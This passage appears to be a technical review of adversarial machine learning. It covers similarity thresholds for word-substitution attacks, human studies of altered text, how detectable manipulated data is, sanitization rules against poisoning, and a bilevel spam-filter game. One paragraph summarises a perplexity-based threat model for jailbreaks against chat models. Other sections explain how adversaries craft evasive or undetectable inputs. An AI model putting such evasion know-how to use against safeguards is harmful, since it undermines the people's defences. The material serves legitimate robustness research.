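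Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that cosine similarity can even be arbitrary. They study simple recommendation models that predict what a user will like by multiplying the user's vector by each item's vector. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If we multiply the first number in every film's vector by 3 and divide the first number in every user's vector by 3, all the predictions stay the same, but the films' vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and their similarity becomes 0.8. Doing the same with the second number instead gives a similarity of −0.8. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, all three sets of vectors satisfy it equally well.

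In other models, the penalties that keep the weights small during training determine the similarities. Steck and colleagues warn that deep networks combine several such penalties, which can have unintended effects on cosine similarities.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts this result but attributes it to the training method. Training that keeps every item vector at length 1 removes the freedom to rescale one coordinate, because rescaling would change the lengths. Adjusting the lengths after training is too late, because the films at (3, 1) and (3, −1) still have a similarity of 0.8 when both vectors are shortened to length 1. Bouhsine's example of training that fixes the length is sentence-transformers, a family of models that compute vectors for whole sentences.

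BERT was originally trained to predict missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Neither task fixes the lengths of its vectors or rewards a small angle between the vectors of texts with similar meanings. Benfield and colleagues' description of BERT as embedding text by cosine similarity is therefore too strong, although similar texts may well end up with similar vectors. Bouhsine's remedy makes the angle between two vectors well defined, but that angle may still not match readers' judgements of which texts mean the same.

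Even within one embedding, a single threshold can be stricter for common words than for rare ones. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) examined 2,710 pairs of uses in which a word had the same meaning both times. The expected similarity fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. A word 1,000 times as frequent as another would therefore have an expected similarity about 0.1 lower, which is more than the difference between thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99.

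### How people judge altered text

Morris and colleagues set out to find thresholds that match human judgement. They started with TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and asked ten online workers to rate their agreement that each one preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 that would count as agreement. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

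Morris and colleagues warn that people asked only whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. A similarity measure can also rate such texts as similar.

They then tightened the attack by raising the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9, based on a survey about pairs of words. With that limit in place, they generated examples at sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, using a version of BERT trained to compare sentences. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the meaning was the same. The revised attack, which also included a grammar checker, succeeded far less often.

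| Dataset | Average meaning rating, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

Most of the original attack's apparent power therefore came from changes that altered the meaning. But 0.98 isn't a safe threshold for sentences in general. When Morris and colleagues removed the limit on individual words and kept the other two conditions, the attack succeeded 53% to 87% of the time, depending on the dataset. The sentence threshold alone blocked relatively few attacks, and the workers had approved only examples that also met the word limit. Benfield and colleagues' model has one vector per email, so it has no equivalent of the word limit.

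*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger study, the survey of 378 people that Dyrmishi's thesis draws on. Participants judged whether reviews of up to 50 words were positive or negative. Some of the reviews had been altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks. Participants chose the original label for 88.8% of the unaltered reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. The share for altered reviews varied widely by attack. It was 55.4%, close to guessing, for two attacks that use a language model to fill in a missing word. For four others, it was above 80% and not significantly different from the share for unaltered reviews.

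The participants also thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked reviews, compared with 21.4% of the genuine ones. Changing more words made a review look more suspicious and its meaning less clear, but had no measurable effect on whether people chose the original label. The label seems to depend more on which words the attack changes than on how many. A limit on the number of changed words could therefore make the adversary's text look more natural without making its labels more reliable.

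Readers don't always notice such changes. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) ran a user study of attacks that alter scientific papers to target AI systems that write peer reviews. Even readers who knew that a paper contained an attack found synonym substitutions hard to spot. A few changed words are probably easier to miss in a paper than in a 50-word review.

The clearest mismatch between automatic scores and human judgement comes from a competition to fool misinformation detectors. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, 2024) took 100 successful attacks on a fact-checking task from each of six teams. Two people judged each pair of original and altered texts, and a third settled disagreements. The automatic score in the table comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 as the highest score.

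| Team | Main type of change | Automatic meaning score | Meaning kept, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.89 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters and word replacement | 0.78 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters and split words | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | Word replacement | 0.68 | 14% |
| OpenFact | Word replacement | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Word replacement and removal | 0.84 | 7% |

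TextTrojaners and OpenFact had higher automatic scores than MMU_NLP, yet people found that these two teams had nearly always changed the meaning. No threshold on this score would separate the good alterations from the bad ones. Przybyła and colleagues note that fact-checking is especially hard because changing 1990 to 1991 can make a true claim false. The two judges disagreed fairly often, but not nearly often enough to explain a gap between 7% and 96%.

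*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), by the TextTrojaners team, reports that 63% of its examples changed the meaning and 30% were nonsense. The team blames the changes in meaning on a language model that chose words to suit the surrounding sentence, which can produce the opposite of the original word. It suspects that deleting words caused much of the nonsense.

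*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) points out that the automatic score compares long texts sentence by sentence and averages the results. If nine sentences are unchanged and score 1, and a tenth now states the opposite and scores 0.3, the average is still 0.93, although a person who reads the whole text sees that its claim has changed. A single vector for a whole email may similarly hide a small but decisive change.

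Natural wording isn't a reliable sign of unchanged meaning either. For *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), linguists compared two altered versions of each of 199 short texts, judging separately which kept the meaning better and which sounded more authentic. Their instructions included an example where replacing "destroy" with "save" sounded more natural than replacing it with "knock", but reversed the meaning.

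For these reasons, *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) distinguishes two success rates. One counts every altered text that fools the classifier and passes a similarity threshold, and the other counts only those that human annotators also judge to have the same meaning as the original. Someone training a spam filter could apply the same check by reading a sample of the simulated spam before training. This is difficult with Benfield and colleagues' model, because the adversary produces vectors and there may be no text to read.

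### When the true label changes

A loose threshold can also allow changes that make the original label wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for small changes to images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that would make people see a different digit.

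The automatic method searched for the image of another digit that was most similar to the original, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and then altered the original to look more like it. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Largest change per pixel, as a share of its range | Method | Images that became another digit |
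|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatic | 21% |
| 0.4 | Automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Researchers had used these limits to train and test models. One model had a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of the test images, it would give the correct original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that now showed a different digit.

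Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the measure of distance. They call a measure aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. With an aligned measure, the learner could choose a limit for each starting point that excludes every change that alters the true label and no others. But anyone who had such a measure could classify new inputs perfectly without training a model. Given one known example of spam and one of legitimate mail, they could give each new message the label of the closer example. Building an aligned measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

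This argument applies to any measure of similarity, including the cosine similarity of embeddings. Suppose the warning made by inserting "do not" into the scam email has a similarity of 0.98 to the original, and the parcel notice has a similarity of 0.85. Any threshold low enough to allow the parcel notice would also allow the warning.

Preserving a text's meaning doesn't always preserve its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a sentence's meaning but can change its correct label. A suitable threshold therefore depends on what the classifier is supposed to detect, as well as on the embedding and the adversary.

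## Limits on movement and the chance of detection

A limit on movement can also reflect the adversary's risk of getting caught. In their regression paper, Benfield and colleagues compare two houses that differ only in their distance from the station. The surveyor's model values the house 1 km away at £500,000 and the one 4 km away at much less. A surveyor would easily catch the more distant house's owner claiming to live next to the station, but might miss a smaller lie.

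This reasoning works if the surveyor has an independent estimate of the true distance. Suppose the estimate comes from a map and has a typical error of 0.3 km. A claim of 1 km for the distant house is off by ten times that error, while a claim of 3.8 km is off by less than the error and could easily be honest. But if the surveyor has only the owner's form, no test of it can distinguish a false claim of 1 km from an honest description of the nearer house.

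A spam filter usually receives the altered message but not the original, so it can't measure how much the message has changed. It can only compare the message with ordinary mail.

Benfield and colleagues also measured which features their simulated sellers changed in a set of 414 property records, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. Even with the similarity limit in place, the sellers changed the distance to the station more than any other feature, so the limit didn't keep their lies about it small. The researchers take the large change as a sign that this feature is hard to exploit. However, an adversary with a movement budget changes each feature of a linear model in proportion to its weight, so the large change may mean only that distance has a large weight.

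### Small changes that stand out

Suppose each property record gives both the distance to the station and the walking time, and honest walking times are 12 minutes per kilometre, with a usual error of about a minute for the whole walk. The owner of the distant house changes 4 km to 3.5 km but leaves the walking time at 48 minutes. A house at 3.5 km should have a walking time of about 42 minutes, so the record is off by six times the usual error. An owner who claims 1 km and 12 minutes has changed both features much more, but the record looks ordinary.

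A movement budget doesn't guarantee that a change will be hard to detect, because even a tiny change can be obvious if it disturbs a regular pattern. Suppose honest owners report the distance to the nearest metre, so about 1 in 100 of their figures happens to end in 00. Dishonest owners always round to the nearest 100 metres, which moves each figure by at most 50 metres but makes every one end in 00.

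### Measuring detectability

A detector can make two kinds of error. It can flag ordinary data, which is a false alarm, or it can let altered data through, which is a miss. Let P be the probability distribution of ordinary data and Q the distribution of altered data. For a test that flags every input in some set A,

false alarm rate + miss rate = P(A) + 1 − Q(A) = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A))

The sum is lowest when Q(A) − P(A) is as large as possible, which happens when the test flags exactly those inputs that are more probable under Q than under P. This largest difference is the total variation distance between P and Q. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Therefore

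lowest possible sum of the two error rates = 1 − total variation distance

A test that flags inputs at random has error rates that sum to 1, so the distance measures how far the best test can improve on guessing. In the rounding example, the best test flags every figure that ends in 00. It has a false alarm rate of 1% and misses nothing, so the distance is 0.99. If dishonest owners' records have the same distribution as honest owners' records, the distance is 0.

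The total variation distance is an upper limit on what any detector can achieve with the same data. A real detector will usually do worse, because it has to estimate both distributions.

### One record and a hundred

Suppose a feature of ordinary records follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the adversary raises it by 0.2 standard deviations. The best test flags values above the midpoint between the two averages. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 2Φ(0.1) − 1 = 0.08, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. The test misclassifies 46% of ordinary records and 46% of altered ones, only slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

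Now suppose the adversary sends 100 independent records, all raised by the same amount, and the detector averages them. The standard deviation of the average is a tenth of that of a single record, so the shift of 0.2 equals 2 standard deviations of the average. The distance becomes 2Φ(1) − 1 = 0.68.

| Records in the batch | Total variation distance | Each error rate at the midpoint | Altered batches caught with 3% false alarms |
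|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 46% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 38% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 16% | 55% |
| 400 | 0.95 | 2% | 98% |

A shift small enough to go undetected in one record may therefore be detected across a whole campaign. To keep the distance constant, the permitted shift per record must be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. To keep the distance at 0.08 over 100 records, an adversary can raise each one by only 0.02 standard deviations.

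These figures assume that the detector is given the direction of the shift and told which records belong together, which makes detection easier. If only 10 of the 100 records come from the adversary and the detector isn't told which, the distance drops back to about 0.08. A spammer who spreads messages across many accounts is harder to detect for this reason.

Small changes to many features add up. Raising each of 100 independent features of a single record by 0.2 standard deviations also gives a distance of 0.68. If the features are normal, independent and equally variable, and the adversary moves every record by the same vector, detectability depends only on the length of that vector, so a movement budget limits it. This result doesn't cover the walking-time example, where the features aren't independent, or the rounding example, where different records move by different amounts.

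The similarity constraint of Benfield and colleagues applies to each record separately, so it does not directly protect the adversary from a detector that pools records.

### Density of ordinary examples

An adversary who wants to look ordinary needs a limit that refers to ordinary data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, combine a term of this kind with a movement budget. They estimate how densely legitimate examples cluster around a point x by adding up a contribution from each nearby example, which shrinks with its distance from x. Within its budget, the simulated adversary then minimizes

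(classifier's score for x) − λ × (estimated density of legitimate examples at x)

A larger λ draws the adversary more strongly towards legitimate data. The density term is a reward rather than a hard limit, so the adversary may still choose an unusual input if the benefit of a lower score outweighs the lost reward.

Biggio and colleagues introduced the density term mainly to make evasion more reliable. Training gives a classifier little information about regions that contain no examples, so its output there is largely arbitrary. A search that follows only the score can get stuck in such a region, at an input that the classifier still blocks. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, they altered a 3 until a classifier took it for a 7. The result looked only slightly like a 7 without the density term, and like a mixture of the two digits with it.

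They also tested classifiers for malicious PDF files, with an adversary that could add structural keywords to a file but not remove any. Without the density term, a linear classifier almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. The term made attacks on this classifier less successful, because imitating legitimate files used up more of the allowed additions. But it made attacks on a neural network more successful, because the search had stalled without it.

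Biggio and colleagues suggest that a classifier could draw a tighter boundary around legitimate data. An attacker would then have to imitate that data closely, which may be impossible for a file that has to carry working malicious code. They expect the tighter boundary would probably also cause more false alarms.

Requiring a message to look ordinary doesn't keep it useful to its sender. In the running example, the spam message starts at (2, 0) and the filter has weights (1, 1). Suppose legitimate messages cluster around (−1, −1), and the adversary may send anything within a distance of 2 from that point. Its best reply is then (−2.41, −2.41), with a score of −4.83, whatever the original message was. Adding a movement budget of 2 changes the best reply to (0.59, −1.41), with a score of −0.83, the same as with the budget alone.

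With a budget of 1, no message satisfies both limits, because the starting point is 3.16 from the centre of the cluster. The adversary then has no allowed reply, and the learner's problem has no defined value. A movement budget alone can't cause this, because the adversary can always leave the message unchanged. Real spam often starts out unlike legitimate mail, so anyone who adds a limit on ordinariness should check that each starting point still has an allowed message.

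### Rules for cleaning data

Defenders against poisoning often remove unusual examples before they train a model. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) describes such a rule as a feasible set, the points on which the defender is willing to train. A sphere rule keeps points within a certain distance of their class average. A slab rule measures distance only along the line between the two class averages.

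Suppose those averages are (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and a point at (−2, 5) has the label of the class centred on (−2, 0). A sphere rule with a radius of 3 removes the point, because it is 5 away from its class average. A slab rule keeps it, because the point is displaced only at right angles to the line between the averages. The slab rule therefore lets an adversary move points further in that direction than the sphere rule does.

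*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) treats the defender's cleaning rule as a constraint in the attacker's optimization problem. The attacker's points must have anomaly scores below the defender's threshold, or they will be removed before training. The paper covers five rules, one of which discards points that a model trained on the full dataset fits badly. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) explains that cleaning rules are based on the assumption that harmful points lie far from clean ones, and that attackers who optimize against the rule can easily violate this assumption.

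*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that if the defender calculates the averages from data that include the attacker's points, the attacker can shift the averages and so change the feasible set. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) avoids this problem by assuming that the defender starts with a clean dataset that the attacker can't corrupt.

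This work concerns poisoning, but a model of evasion can use the same kind of set. If a spam filter runs a fixed check before it classifies a message, a spammer gains nothing by sending messages that fail the check. The learner can then use the check as a lower-level constraint without guessing how much real spammers change their messages. Sphere and slab rules are easy to include because both produce convex sets. However, many messages that each pass the check may still form an unusual cluster, which could reveal the campaign.

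### Limits on whole sequences

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) limit how unusual an entire sequence of data may be. They study software agents performing simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, while an adversary alters what the agents observe. Their limit uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q, which is the average of log(P/Q) over data from P.

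The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and adds up over independent records. For the shift of 0.2 standard deviations, it is 0.02 for one record and 2 for 100 records. A limit on the divergence also limits detectability, because the total variation distance can't exceed the square root of half the divergence. For one record, the distance is therefore at most 0.1, close to its actual value of 0.08.

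A small example from Franzmeyer and colleagues shows that drastic changes can leave the distribution unchanged. An agent starts in one of two states, red or blue, and must choose an action that suits the state. Red occurs a third of the time and blue two thirds. The agent's average reward is 1 if it sees the true state.

| Adversary | How often the agent sees red | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 |
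| Always reports the wrong state | 2/3 | 0 |
| Reports red as blue every time, and blue as red half the time | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Always reporting the wrong state does the most damage, but it doubles how often the agent sees red, so the agent could detect the attack over repeated runs. The adversary in the last row also gives a false report two thirds of the time, and each false report replaces one state with its opposite, but the divergence is 0, so no test of the observations can reveal the attack.

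An agent that could also see its rewards would soon notice that they had fallen, but Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent can't rely on its rewards. Detectability therefore depends on what information the detector has.

In four standard control tasks, the researchers applied the same movement budget to their own divergence-limited attacks and to existing attacks. A detector with a 3% false alarm rate caught the existing attacks almost every time but rarely caught the divergence-limited ones. The movement budget can't explain this difference, since it was the same for all the attacks. The existing attacks did more damage if detection had no consequences. When the researchers counted the damage as zero in every run that the detector flagged, the existing attacks scored close to zero and the divergence-limited ones did best.

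The researchers adjusted the divergence limit in each task to this detector's sensitivity, so a better detector might catch more of their attacks. They also showed videos of two tasks to ten people, who usually found the existing attacks suspicious. The participants were about as likely to accept a divergence-limited run as a normal one, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

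The experiments also suggest that randomized smoothing works better against small movements than large ones. This defence adds random noise to the observations so that small changes to them have less effect. It improved performance under attack by 61% on average when the movement budget was 0.05, but by only 15% when the budget was 0.2. Defences of this kind can deal with small movements, and detectors can deal with conspicuous ones, so the hardest case is a large movement that looks ordinary.

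Unlike the similarity limit, a divergence limit in a bilevel program would be a single condition on all of the adversary's data. It would also be harder to calculate. Franzmeyer and colleagues had to use an approximation in the larger tasks, and an adversary who controls only a few messages gives the learner little data for estimating a distribution.

### Perplexity limits for text

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each word. If the probabilities of four successive words are 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. Replacing the last word with a random string that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity to 178.

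*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses perplexity to limit attacks in robustness tests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse. The paper measures perplexity with an N-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. The most effective attacks tended to have much higher perplexity than real text, so a limit based on ordinary text would rule out many of them in their existing form.

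Testers could instead measure a prompt's perplexity with the chat model itself. The paper argues that each attack would then take a lot of computation, and a model might appear robust only because testers couldn't run enough attempts. Attacks take less computation with an N-gram model, so a low success rate is better evidence of robustness.

In the earlier spam example, a perplexity limit would probably exclude the random letters. It would probably allow the scam that the spammer rewrote as a parcel notice, because the limit doesn't depend on the starting text. It would also allow a word-for-word copy of an order confirmation, which is useless to the spammer. Averaging over a long text can also hide a short odd passage. If 99 words each have a probability of 0.1, adding one one-in-a-million word raises the perplexity from 10 to only 11.2.

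Perplexity is computed from text, so it can't directly limit an adversary who edits embedding vectors. It also jumps when one word replaces another, but the solution method of Benfield and colleagues needs constraints that vary smoothly.

### When the learner sets the detection threshold

Tightening the similarity threshold δ changes only the learner's model of the adversary, which real attackers don't have to follow, whereas tightening a detection threshold changes which messages get through. The learner therefore shouldn't choose δ by minimizing its loss against the simulated adversary. A stricter δ can only reduce that loss, so the learner would always pick the strictest value and end up modelling an adversary that barely changes its data.

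This may not be possible, because a strict detection threshold also rejects honest data. Suppose a feature of the honest data follows a normal distribution, and the detector rejects any value too far above the average.

| Highest accepted value, in standard deviations above average | Honest data rejected | Adversary's room above the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3 |

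A looser threshold accepts more honest data but also lets the adversary change its data further. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 accepts another 13.6% of the honest data, while raising it from 2 to 3 accepts only another 2.1%, although each increase extends the adversary's limit by the same amount.

A bilevel program can include this choice. With τ for the detection threshold, R(τ) for the share of honest data that the detector rejects and c for the cost of rejecting it, the learner's problem becomes

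min over w and τ of [ max over X in S(w, τ) of F(w, X) ] + c·R(τ)

The threshold τ now appears in the adversary's constraint, so the learner has to anticipate how the adversary responds to each value of τ as well as to each set of weights.

*Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar trade-off for poisoning. A data collector discards values beyond a cut-off, and an adversary decides how extreme to make its false values. The collector loses accuracy both from the false values it keeps and from the honest ones it discards. The numbers below are illustrative but fit the paper's assumptions about the relative size of these losses. Each cell gives the collector's payoff and then the adversary's.

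| | Adversary sends mild values | Adversary sends extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Collector uses a loose cut-off | −3, 2 | −11, 10 |
| Collector uses a strict cut-off | −8, 0 | −8, 0 |

If the collector sets a loose cut-off, the adversary does best with extreme values, and the collector would then have done better with a strict cut-off. In a single round where both choose at once, the only stable outcome is a strict cut-off and extreme values, with payoffs of −8 and 0. Both players would prefer a loose cut-off and mild values, with payoffs of −3 and 2.

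Fu and colleagues argue that the better outcome is possible when the rounds continue indefinitely, because the collector can tighten the cut-off after seeing extreme values. They model all the attackers as a single coordinated player. Independent spammers have less reason to hold back, since a spammer who sends mild messages can still suffer when somebody else provokes a stricter filter.

### Accepting more of the adversary's data

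A looser threshold can also be worthwhile because it changes the adversary's incentives. Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues (2026), in *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations*, consider a data collector who gives the same calculation to two computers. One is honest and the other belongs to an adversary, but the collector doesn't know which is which. The honest answer is always within a distance Δ of the truth. If the two answers are at most ηΔ apart, the collector accepts and averages them. Like the surveyor's map, the honest answer gives the collector an independent reading of the truth.

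The collector announces η first, and the adversary then decides how much error to add. The adversary wants the average to be wrong, but it also wants the collector to accept the answers, because a rejected answer earns no reward and has no influence. In the model, an adversary with several equally good choices picks the one that is worst for the collector.

Two honest answers are never more than 2Δ apart, so η = 2 might seem the obvious choice. In one example, each answer is a pair of numbers, Δ is 1, and the collector's payoff is 25 times the probability of acceptance minus the mean squared error.

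| Threshold η | Pairs accepted | Mean squared error | Collector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 1.56 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 5.54 | 14.4 |
| 8 | 94% | 13.30 | 10.2 |

The collector's best threshold is 5, at which the adversary's best answer is 4.49 away from the truth. An answer within 4 of the truth would always pass and one more than 6 away never would, so the adversary accepts some risk of rejection in return for a larger error. At η = 2, the adversary takes a bigger risk, and the collector rejects more than half of the pairs.

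The game allows only thresholds of 2 or more, at which two honest answers always pass. Loosening the threshold therefore doesn't affect pairs of honest answers, but it lets the collector keep honest answers that it would otherwise discard along with the adversary's.

The result depends heavily on how much the collector values acceptance. If the weight were 5 instead of 25, the payoffs at the three thresholds would be 0.7, −1.6 and −8.6, and the strictest would be best. The original paper in the series, *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024), includes a case in which the adversary loses relatively little from rejection. The collector's best choice is then η = 2, and the adversary responds with errors so large that the collector accepts nothing.

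To find the best threshold, the collector must know how the adversary weighs error against acceptance. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) describes later work in which the collector instead learns a good threshold from repeated rounds.

They also prove that an adversary who adapts its error to the true answer gains no advantage at any threshold. The collector's decision to accept and the error in the average depend only on the errors in the two answers. An adversary who ignores the truth can therefore do just as well by drawing errors at random from the adaptive adversary's overall mixture. This result doesn't carry over to spam filtering, because the filter's score depends on the message's content, and a spammer who knows the original message can choose a change that suits it.

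## Solving the game with a limited adversary

Brückner and Scheffer could replace their penalised adversary with a formula because the adversary always has exactly one best reply, which changes smoothly with the filter's weights. A hard limit can remove both properties. Suppose the adversary may change each feature of the spam message (2, 0) by at most 1, and the filter's first weight is 1.

| Weights | Adversary's best reply | Score | Learner's loss |
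|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | (1, −1) | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| (1, 0) | (1, anything from −1 to 1) | 1 | 0.31 |
| (1, −0.1) | (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.34 |

As the second weight passes through 0, the second feature of the adversary's best reply jumps from −1 to 1. At 0, the adversary has infinitely many best replies. The learner's loss is continuous, but it has a sharp corner at 0, where it is lowest. A method that relies on the slope of the loss can therefore fail at the minimum.

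### Two value functions

Benfield and colleagues do not need a formula for the adversary's best reply. They define φ(w) as the lowest loss the adversary can reach within its limits when the weights are w. The adversary's data X are then a best reply if they stay within the limits, g(X) ≤ 0, and achieve that lowest loss, f(w, X) ≤ φ(w). A second value function, φₚ(w), is the learner's loss under the best reply that is worst for it. The learner chooses w to minimise φₚ(w).

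The method searches for weights, messages and multipliers that satisfy four conditions. The symbol ∇ stands for a function's slopes with respect to the variables in the subscript, and ∇g stands for the slopes of the limits with respect to the messages.

1. ∇_w F(w, X) = 0. With the messages held fixed, no small change in the weights would reduce the learner's loss at a steady rate.
2. ∇_X f(w, X) + ∇g(X)ᵀβ̂ = 0. The adversary can't gain from a small change that its limits allow.
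3. ∇_X F(w, X) − λ∇_X f(w, X) − ∇g(X)ᵀβ = 0. Among the adversary's best replies, no small change would hurt the learner more.
4. The multipliers λ, β and β̂ are at least 0, and every message is within its limit. The entries of β and β̂ for a message are 0 unless the message is exactly at its limit.

Each multiplier measures what a constraint is worth to one of the players.

| Multiplier | Constraint | What it measures |
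|---|---|---|
| β̂ (one per message) | The limit in the adversary's own problem | How fast the adversary's loss would fall if the limit were looser |
| λ (a single number) | The requirement that the reply be a best one | How fast the learner's loss would rise if the adversary accepted a slightly worse result |
| β (one per message) | The limit in the search for the worst best reply | How fast the learner's loss would rise if the limit were looser in this search only |

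For example, with weights (1, 1) and a movement budget of 1, the adversary moves (2, 0) to (1.29, −0.71). Condition 2 gives β̂ = 0.91, so raising the budget by 0.01 would lower the adversary's loss by about 0.009. Condition 3 holds for any λ ≥ 0 when β = 0.51 + 0.91λ.

### Turning the conditions into equations

Condition 4 contains inequalities, which equation solvers can't handle directly. Benfield and colleagues rewrite it with the Fischer–Burmeister function:

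ϑ(a, b) = √(a² + b²) − a − b

This is 0 exactly when neither a nor b is negative and at least one is 0. Here a is a multiplier and b is the slack, the amount by which a message's similarity exceeds the threshold.

| Multiplier a | Slack b | ϑ(a, b) | Condition 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Holds |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | Holds |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Fails, because both are positive |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | Fails, because the message breaks its limit |

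The function has a corner at (0, 0), so it has no ordinary derivative there, and the method uses a fixed substitute at that point.

The full system has more equations than unknowns, because the messages appear in both condition 2 and condition 3. With two messages of 512 numbers each, there are 1,541 unknowns and 2,565 equations. Benfield and colleagues therefore use the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which tries to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Write Φ for the list of errors in the equations and J for its slopes. At each iteration, the method finds the step d that solves

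(JᵀJ + vI) d = −JᵀΦ

where I is the identity matrix and v is a positive number that prevents excessively large steps. In a problem with one unknown, an error of 1 and a slope of 0.1, Newton's method would take a step of −10. With v = 0.1 the step is only −0.91. The algorithm makes v smaller as the errors shrink, so close to a solution it behaves more like Newton's method.

The algorithm takes the full step if this reduces the squared error by a set proportion. Otherwise it tries shorter steps. If the original direction doesn't reduce the error steeply enough, the algorithm switches to the direction of steepest descent.

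Benfield and colleagues also stop the algorithm when it stagnates. After a minimum number of iterations, it ends once the size of the errors, divided by their size one iteration earlier, reaches a chosen ratio. If that ratio were 0.99, the algorithm would stop when an iteration reduced the errors by 1% or less. This saves time, but the errors may still be large. For example, the equation z² + 1 = 0 has no real solution, so a method that minimises the squared error will settle at z = 0, where the error is 1.

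### What the theorem assumes

Benfield and colleagues prove that a local minimum of φₚ satisfies the four conditions if three assumptions hold:

- Continuity: after any sufficiently small change in the weights, the adversary still has a worst best reply close to the original one. The technical name is inner semicontinuity.
- Regular limits: roughly, a message that has reached its limit can move back inside it by a small change in some direction. The cosine limit meets this assumption for any nonzero message when δ is strictly between −1 and 1.
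- Calmness: if the adversary may fall short of its best loss by a small amount θ, the replies this adds must lie within a fixed multiple of θ of an exact solution, where the weights may also shift slightly.

*A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (Stein and Zemkoho, 2026) calls inner semicontinuity a strong requirement that is very difficult to verify in practice. Zemkoho also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

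Calmness can fail even in a simple game. With Brückner and Scheffer's penalty and ρ = 1, the adversary can move a message sideways by 0.014 from its best position while raising its loss by only 0.0001. The distance is 141 times the increase in loss, and this ratio grows to 1,414 when the increase is 0.000001, so no fixed multiple of the increase can bound the distance. The four conditions then have no solution with nonzero weights. The penalised adversary has no hard limit, so condition 2 becomes ∇_X f = 0. Condition 3 then requires ∇_X F = 0, which is impossible because the learner's logistic loss always changes when a message moves along w.

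Under these assumptions, the four conditions are necessary for a local minimum but not sufficient. A maximum or a saddle point can also satisfy them, just as the slope of −w² is 0 at its maximum. If the adversary's problem isn't convex, condition 2 may also hold at a reply that is far from the adversary's best. Benfield and colleagues accept that any algorithm for their problem will probably find only points that satisfy conditions like these, which may not be minima.

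### When the pessimistic assumption matters

In the text model, as in the two-feature example, both players' losses depend on a changed message only through its score, so the pessimistic assumption changes nothing.

To prove that the adversary can have several best replies, Benfield and colleagues shift value from one feature to another while keeping the score the same. With weights (1, 1), for example, (3, −1) becomes (2, 0). These ties make no difference to the learner.

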